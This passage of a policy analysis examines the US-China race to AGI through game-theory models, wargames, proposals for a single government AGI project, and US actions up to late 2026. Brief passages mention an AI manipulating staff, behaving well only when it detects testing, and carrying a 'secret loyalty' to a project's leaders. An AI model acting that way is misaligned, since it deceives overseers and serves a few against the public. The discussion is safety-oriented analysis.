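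*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose between steady development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from accidents, misuse and war.

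Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Each country can expect 6 if both develop steadily and 6 − c if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c, or 8 − c, and the steady country can expect 4 − c. The table below sets c to 1. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | China steady | China accelerates |
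|---|---|---|
| US steady | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is steady, the United States gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by being steady. If China accelerates, the United States gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by being steady. Accelerating is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by being steady. Now suppose the cost is 3.

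| Trust dilemma (c = 3) | China steady | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US steady | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| US accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States should now be steady if China is steady, since 6 is better than 5, and accelerate if China accelerates, since 3 is better than 1. The two countries could settle on either mutual restraint or a race. Only the cost, c, has changed between the tables. The game switches when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the gain a country expects from accelerating alone, before subtracting c. Here that gain is 2.

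How much trust a government needs in a trust dilemma depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that shows restraint alone gets 0. If the chance that China shows restraint is q, the United States can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better if q is above about 11%. With the payoffs in the second table above, q has to be above 67%.

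This matters for verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because a race would be so much worse than restraint. A government that saw racing as only moderately dangerous would need much better evidence that others were complying. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to spot, since it would need huge data centres unlike those used for most civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

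### What short timelines do to the choice

Abraham and colleagues also studied what happens when countries keep investing, round after round, until AGI arrives. In the simplest version, each country chooses a pace and sticks to it. While they wait, they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both are steady, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable if

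((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 2 − 1 = 1. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, restraint is stable when steady development earns more than 0.25 extra per round. If the chance is 50%, the extra return has to exceed 1. Everyday profits therefore do less to hold countries back as AGI seems closer.

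With a cost of 3, however, the second bracket is −1. Restraint then holds even if accelerating earns extra money in the meantime, up to 0.25 per round when AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and up to 1 when the chance is 50%. Short timelines give the final outcome more weight relative to the returns along the way, so they strengthen the case for racing only if the prize is larger than the cost. If the prize is smaller, they strengthen the case for restraint.

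The model simplifies in important ways. It assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and beliefs, and that one country accelerating creates as much danger as both accelerating. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts on its AGI panel warned against treating the rivalry with China as a simple or symmetric race. Abraham and colleagues themselves note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about adopting them widely.

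### How much safety a leader can afford

Countries that race can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has some capability and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.

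Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

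s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety Δ/e | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the second row, for example, a leader that tried a safety level of 0.5 would lose, because the follower could overtake with a level just under 0.3 and would prefer that to the 0.25 it could expect from letting the leader win. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to 0.2.

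Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. The next table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. It gives the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
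| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger usually rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capability, because they can then judge when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. But if capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does, and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner will probably be strong enough to win safely. And when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners matters a lot, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

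This result seems to conflict with Katzke and Futerman's call for verification. An inspection is meant to show whether a rival is keeping its promise, while the teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are. But inspectors might learn both, and Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that proves a state is complying can also reveal enough to threaten its security. Secrecy isn't a simple answer either, because it makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

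### When a state programme would reduce the danger

Under the formula Δ/e, a crash programme helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If a programme doubles the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, the chance falls to 20%. If enmity doubles as well, the chance stays at 60%, and the government has spent money without reducing the risk. If China responds with its own programme, so that the lead grows only to 0.3 while enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 70%.

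The model assumes both teams have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. If the United States leads, the safety of its project therefore depends only on how much China would mind an American victory. A president who announced that the winner would dominate the world would make the American project more dangerous, even if the announcement had no effect on the technology, while a credible promise to share the benefits would make it safer.

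Armstrong and colleagues did not give their teams the option of stopping, and they assumed that a disaster is never worse than losing by the widest margin. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two countries choose whether to race or pause, and an uncontrolled superintelligence can be far worse for them than a rival's victory. Both pause out of self-interest if the harm would be great enough, and both race if it would be small, most likely when they are nearly level. In between, some cases resemble the trust dilemma, and in others the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

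That last outcome counts against the hope that one country could make the world safe by stopping alone. But Roussel and colleagues also found that restraint becomes easier when winning brings less of an advantage, and when countries are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Official claims that AGI is close and will be decisive make restraint harder, because they raise both the expected advantage of winning and countries' confidence that superintelligence can be built.

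The paper's estimate of the danger is partly a guess. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Going by the paper's description, these surveys did not measure how much a race adds to the risk. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

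Another RAND researcher found a similar turning point, starting from more pessimistic assumptions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each made the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation could appear only once he added dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

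### What happens when people play out the race

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise that facilitators ran over four years. Players took the roles of states, including the United States and China, and of AI developers that were competing to build radically transformative AI. In the games, countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, which is why Katzke and Futerman cite the exercise. Its designers thought such countries would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty protected their independence after a rival used the technology.

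This is weak evidence that a race could cause a war. The findings come from what facilitators noticed over many games, not from a controlled comparison. Players also risk nothing when they order an attack, while a real leader could lose a city.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a different exercise at RAND. Participants advised the American president after learning that China had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain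 a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

Everyone saw the same crisis, so they disagreed largely because of what they already believed about AI. The exercise can't show how China would have reacted to any of the recommendations, because all the participants were on the American side. It also began with a Chinese crash programme, which critics said the Commission had failed to show existed. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of such simulations, but more runs of the same design would not remove these limits.

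### If the rival races anyway

Katzke and Futerman accept that a country in a trust dilemma should race if it expects its rival to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider equally catastrophic whether or not China kept control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

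The example leaves out the risks of war and dictatorship. If these added another 15 percentage points to the risk of building, the total would be 25% and the United States should stop. The 20% could also change. An American crash programme could persuade China to start its own, while an agreement that both sides could verify might bring the figure below 10%. The example is therefore a reason not to stop alone when facing a determined rival, but a much weaker reason to start a race when the rival may not be racing.

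### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of an American project often say that a large lead would let the United States slow down near the end and make the system safe. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* supports them, because a longer lead allows more safety if enmity stays the same. Katzke and Futerman reply that the plan needs a secure lead, which would give China its strongest reason to attack. If the race is close enough that China still hopes to catch up, the United States has no time to slow down.

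A lead also helps only if the leader uses it for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it gains nothing by finishing early. A real government might want to use the system against its rivals before they caught up, and officials who had spent years warning about China would find it hard to order a delay. Barnett and Scher list questions a national project would have to answer, including how to measure its lead, which safety research to give to AI systems once they can do it, and how to recognise that its approach has become too dangerous. Without good answers, the project could lose its lead before using it. For example, officials might believe they are six months ahead and set aside four months for safety work. If spies have already cut the real lead to three months, the rival finishes first by a month.

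### Which premises carry the conclusion

Rejecting the belief in a decisive advantage makes the war and coup scenarios less likely, but it also removes much of the reason to hurry, so it does not save the case for a crash programme. According to Roussel and colleagues, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges that belief directly.

The argument depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. If a government wants dominance enough to accept a serious risk of ruin, it will race even when its rival shows restraint. The trust dilemma then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would only learn from verification that the other was cheating. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption from the people they are criticising, and don't argue that the American and Chinese governments actually think defensively.

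How likely the dangers are matters most, and the racers' beliefs don't settle that. Those beliefs imply that losing control would be catastrophic and that a rival would have a motive to attack. But they don't show that loss of control or an attack is likely enough to outweigh the danger of China getting there first. Even a tenfold increase in the chance of losing control, from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, would leave it far below the 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example. A government could share both of the racers' beliefs and still reasonably decide to race if it put the risk that low, thought China would never attack, and expected its own institutions to hold.

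## Putting all frontier development in one government project

The US-China Commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI but did not specify what would happen to the companies already trying to build it. At least three policies would fit its wording. The government could pay for AI work and leave companies to do it, as it does with fighter jets. It could control what companies may train, release or export, without paying for anything. Or it could merge the companies into one project and stop anyone else from building frontier models, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

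People often call all of these "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word can obscure as much as it explains. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) uses it for a process that starts with subsidies, equity stakes and national-security vetoes, and concludes that this process has already begun. By that standard, most large defence suppliers are partly nationalised too, and none of those measures combines rival laboratories into one project.

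### Degrees of state control

Funding and control don't have to go together. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) describes contracts worth up to $200 million each that four AI companies signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon got the use of their AI, and the companies kept competing with one another. In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly exercised control without funding, by restricting exports of two Anthropic models for 18 days.

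| Step | What the government gains | Power usually cited |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Use of AI, and influence as a big customer | Procurement law and money from Congress |
| Security and release rules | A say in how companies guard and release models | Contract terms, voluntary agreements or a new law |
| Export limits | A way to keep models, chips and money in the country | Export controls and emergency economic powers |
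| Compelled production | First claim on chips, services and facilities | Defense Production Act |
| Part ownership | A share of profits, perhaps with votes | Negotiated purchase or a new law |
| Nationalisation | Ownership of the company | An act of Congress, with compensation |

A president can take many of the steps on this list without Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could use this power to stop a company from moving its money or model weights overseas, and that neither this law nor export controls need a vote in Congress. Nationalisation does need a vote. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his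 own authority, even during the Korean War.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law behind the priority ratings the Commission wanted, comes closest to letting a president merge the industry by decree. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Act also lets the president control how the market distributes materials and facilities essential to national defence. By sending the scarcest chips to one project, a president might make frontier training impossible anywhere else without the government owning any company. Experts disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

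The Act's reach also depends on who uses it. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using it to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, though the Act gives no clear power to do that. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

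Courts can limit these powers, but not predictably. Anthropic sued after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

Government ownership of AI companies is also separate from combining their development in one project. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) points out that the Pentagon has bought stakes in key suppliers without ever stating a legal basis. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). Even under that proposal,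 the three companies would still build their models separately.

### The case from security

The most common reason given for a full merger is to prevent the theft of model weights. The usual benchmark is a 2024 RAND report that sets out a series of security levels for protecting them. The highest, Security Level 5, is for systems that would be top-priority targets for the world's most capable intelligence services. It requires developers to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication at the hardware level and inspect devices routinely. They must also mask the faint signals, such as changes in timing, that a spy can use to work out what a chip is doing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

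*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. Its public evidence includes a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, hackers backed by the Chinese state who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data, and a Chinese group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that China tries to steal from American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but none involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

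The more alarming claims come from people the Harrises don't name. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said managers left them unfixed for months. Former special forces operators toured a data centre and said an attack costing under $30,000, using a method blacked out in the published text, could disable a $2 billion facility. A security manager there estimated repairs would take at least six months. The claim that China has penetrated every frontier laboratory rests heavily on the judgement of former officials. People who know about such weaknesses have good reasons to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how typical these stories are or whether anyone has since fixed the flaws.

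The Harrises want new data centres in remote places, stricter vetting and an offensive counterintelligence team to disrupt Chinese projects. However, most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast. They suggest a partnership with the companies, in which a department, probably Energy, would oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also want the government to secure the existing laboratories whether or not it starts a national project. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also treat securing private laboratories as a government responsibility, which doesn't require merging them.

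### Whether one project is easier to protect

A merger has to offer something that government protection of several companies would not, so it should be compared with protected companies rather than with companies as they are now. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five companies and each has a 5% chance a year of losing its weights to a foreign state. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its weights in a given year is about 23%. A single project with a 15% risk would be safer, even though its risk is three times that of any one company. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 2%, their combined risk would be about 10%, and merging them would increase the risk of theft.

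*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similarly conditional answer. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to defend and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke serious attacks before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying.

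### Whether one project is easier to slow

Competing companies are hard to slow because any that pauses falls behind those that continue. A regulator has to stop all of them at about the same time, while the head of a single project can stop it with one order. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this a key advantage of centralisation, since one set of limits would apply to all the work and no careless competitor could profit from ignoring them. Each extra developer also increases the chance that somebody builds a system nobody can control.

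Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete for chips and promotion. Rivalry also does some good, because companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. A government could also slow separate companies by requiring a central body's approval before they train a significantly more capable model. This would give it much of the power to slow development that a merger would, if the regulator could keep up with the companies, though Forethought concedes that it might not.

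The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work near the end. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, and might do so faster. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer lead, the United States might not use it, since a pause would be politically awkward. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race.

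Some supporters say a merger is coming anyway, so people should focus on making it go well. They expect training runs to become so expensive that only one developer can afford them. Forethought replies that rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works against monopolies, and the government can meet its military needs through contracts.

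### Rules for a project that goes ahead

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the American government has already taken direct control of AGI development, probably to build AGI before its adversaries do, and that AGI could be catastrophic if the project is careless. She takes no position on whether a merger is likely or wise, and asks only what would make the project less dangerous. Her priorities are to keep measuring how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She proposes seven features for the project, based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

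| Feature | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Fast reporting and protected dissent | Researchers notice a danger, but leaders hear of it too late or not at all |
| Emergency pauses and checkpoints | Dangerous work continues because nobody on the spot may stop it |
| A board with binding powers | Officials ignore the technical experts |
| Separate audit and risk-monitoring teams | People with an interest in continuing judge the risks themselves |
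| A project to develop verification | Leaders want an agreement with China but can't check compliance |
| Separate intelligence and crisis planning | The project races an imagined rival, or meets a crisis with no plan |
| A plan for automated research | AI speeds up the work until people can't supervise it |

The pause rules are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, with the board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could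 abuse such a rule, but considers the risk acceptable because a false alarm could end within an hour.

The project would also pause before and after the main training run, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each pause, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. More than a simple majority of the board would have to agree to continue.

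The board is a response to the Manhattan Project, where four physicists advised the committee on the bomb's use but had no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would make technical experts full members and have Congress give them the power to refuse permission. Her closest models are two American nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Intelligence staff would work separately from the builders, because the builders might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of how close Germany and the Soviet Union were to a bomb.

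She wants a hard limit on how much automation may speed up research. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

American regulators require nuclear reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for an AI system, and a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause and would reach AGI later. A government that created the project to win a race would have a strong reason to weaken those rules.

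### How a small group could take power

People planning a coup normally need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would need far fewer of them. The Harrises warn that one person at a console might be able to launch crippling cyberattacks or mass persuasion campaigns without anyone else approving or even knowing.

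Forethought argues that the leaders of a single project could seize power more easily, for several reasons. They could keep the best systems for themselves, because no competitor would force them to sell. They could also give the AI a "secret loyalty", meaning that it appears to serve the public but covertly serves them, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect it. The project would also be close to the government, so fewer independent institutions could resist. The public would probably have less access to advanced AI, and so less power.

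Private companies could be dangerous in the same way. The Harrises quote a researcher who considered the head of one leading laboratory among the worst people to run a government project. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from "oligarchs" for this reason. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has said that a government project might be a better way to build AGI, though he thinks it unlikely on the current path. But the head of a single project might not face rivals with similar technology or a government that doesn't depend on him, as the head of one company among several does.

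One proposed check is to divide authority. The Harrises suggest borrowing from the command of nuclear weapons, with several people approving major decisions independently and nobody using a highly persuasive model alone. But nuclear officers have only a few choices, whereas a person can ask an AI system for almost anything, so somebody would also have to check the instructions. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would also divide power, but she limits it to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. It could refuse to approve an unsafe system but would have little say if a president misused a safe one. She also wants a plan for responding to an attempted coup inside the project, possibly with military intervention, which would work only if the plotters did not already control the armed forces.

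Congress could set up the board by law, appoint a special inspector general and require regular reports. Its strongest hold over any programme is its control of funding, where security and accountability conflict. The Harrises want funding that doesn't expire at the end of each year, so that budget fights can't freeze the project, and they admit that Congress would lose some power. Congress would also have to organise itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both houses that month, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

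As a further check, the government could publish the rules for its AI's behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their models. One rule could be that the system must refuse to help anyone, whatever their rank, seize power illegally. Staff and legislators could then test the system against this rule. But publishing the rule wouldn't prove that engineers had trained the system to follow it, or that the leaders had no second version without it. To verify this, independent inspectors would need access to the training records and to every copy in use, which is hard to arrange in a secret project.

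Forethought's main objection to all these checks is that a single project would obey them only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could drop once they had enough power. A company with rivals, by contrast, must sell its services and guard its reputation to survive. Forethought would prefer a narrower project that does only the basic training and safety testing, and shares models close to the frontier with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have strong AI of their own if the project's leaders turned against them, but thieves would also have more places to steal the models from.

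Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The guess depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's much higher estimate of that chance under careless development could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a project that one order can stop. They would still need some reason to think the people in charge would give the order.

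## What the US government has done so far

By late November 2026 President Trump had launched a programme to use AI in science, set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models, and appointed a task force to advise him. The United States had not merged its AI companies or announced a project to build AGI. The orders and budgets are much more modest than those of a crash programme, though officials have described some of these measures in such terms.

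### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But its stated purpose is to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery", and it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

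The order puts the Energy Department in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, rented cloud computing and decades of federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for particular sciences. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would then test hypotheses and in some fields direct robotic laboratories. A team looking for a better battery material, for example, might use a model to narrow a million candidates to fifty, have robots make and test those, and train the model on the results.

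The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to find available computers, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review robotic laboratories. He had until 21 August 2026, day 270, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. He must also report to the president every year.

The order does call for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the platform has to support large-scale training, so some of what the department builds could help a later AGI project. The work agencies have planned is more specific. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* lists research into chronic disease, electricity grids and semiconductor manufacturing, as well as a Pentagon and Energy Department effort to speed up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapons components. Apart from the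 weapons effort, the planned work is closer to the public, Apollo-style programme that Chessen and Martell wanted than to a secret race for a single weapon.

The Genesis Mission's timetable is also too slow for a race. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double American scientific productivity within a decade, but people with short timelines expect transformative AI well before then.

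### How much money Genesis has

FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* covers the programme's early spending, and its *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* covers where the programme stood a year after launch.

| Item | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First investments, December 2025 | $320 million | Announced for a science cloud, AI models and related projects |
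| Call for research teams, March 2026 | $293 million | Department has chosen the teams |
| Federal agencies' commitments | over $5 billion | Pledged by about 15 agencies |
| Companies' commitments | $2.5 billion | Pledged as compute, access to models and similar help |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| Senate draft for Genesis-related work, 2027 | up to about $468 million | Congress has not passed it |

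These amounts overlap, so adding them up doesn't give a total budget. The Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If money from the March call covers all of them, the average award is about $1 million.

The $5 billion is the hardest figure to interpret. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but doesn't separate new money from money the agencies would have spent anyway. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who runs Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

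Other science budgets could shrink while Genesis grows. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis awards but pointed out that Trump had also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 55% (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The foundation paid for much of the research that led to modern AI.

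Even if the agencies and companies spent all $7.5 billion in one year, that would be about 3% of the annual budget that Berg and Ho imagined for an AI Manhattan Project, and about 1% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis was "limited by funding". The department is operating at the previous year's funding levels until 11 December, because Congress has not agreed a new budget.

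### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on frontier models gives officials no authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing these models. Despite its reputation, the order doesn't rule out licences for new models, because officials can still use powers they have under other laws and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

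The difference mattered within two weeks, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls on Anthropic that restricted two of its models for 18 days. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime".

Participation in the order's testing program is voluntary for AI developers. The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to help develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The agency's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that organizations such as banks or power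 companies can find their own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the government's examination, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developers couldn't reliably control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

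Much of the rest of the order is about cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their systems. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The government would be unlikely to regret these steps even if transformative AI took another fifteen years to arrive.

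The review system is harder to judge because the administration decided not to publish it. Officials briefed only a handful of companies, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that other companies might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

A national security memorandum that June directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy advanced models from several companies and depend less on any one of them, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. This also suggests that the government was not moving toward a merger.

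### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The name comes from an order he had signed five days earlier, which required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in much of their official writing (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). The force won't build superintelligence or work as a research laboratory.

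Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group responsible for coordinating federal AI policy and keeping America ahead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff.

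The force has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

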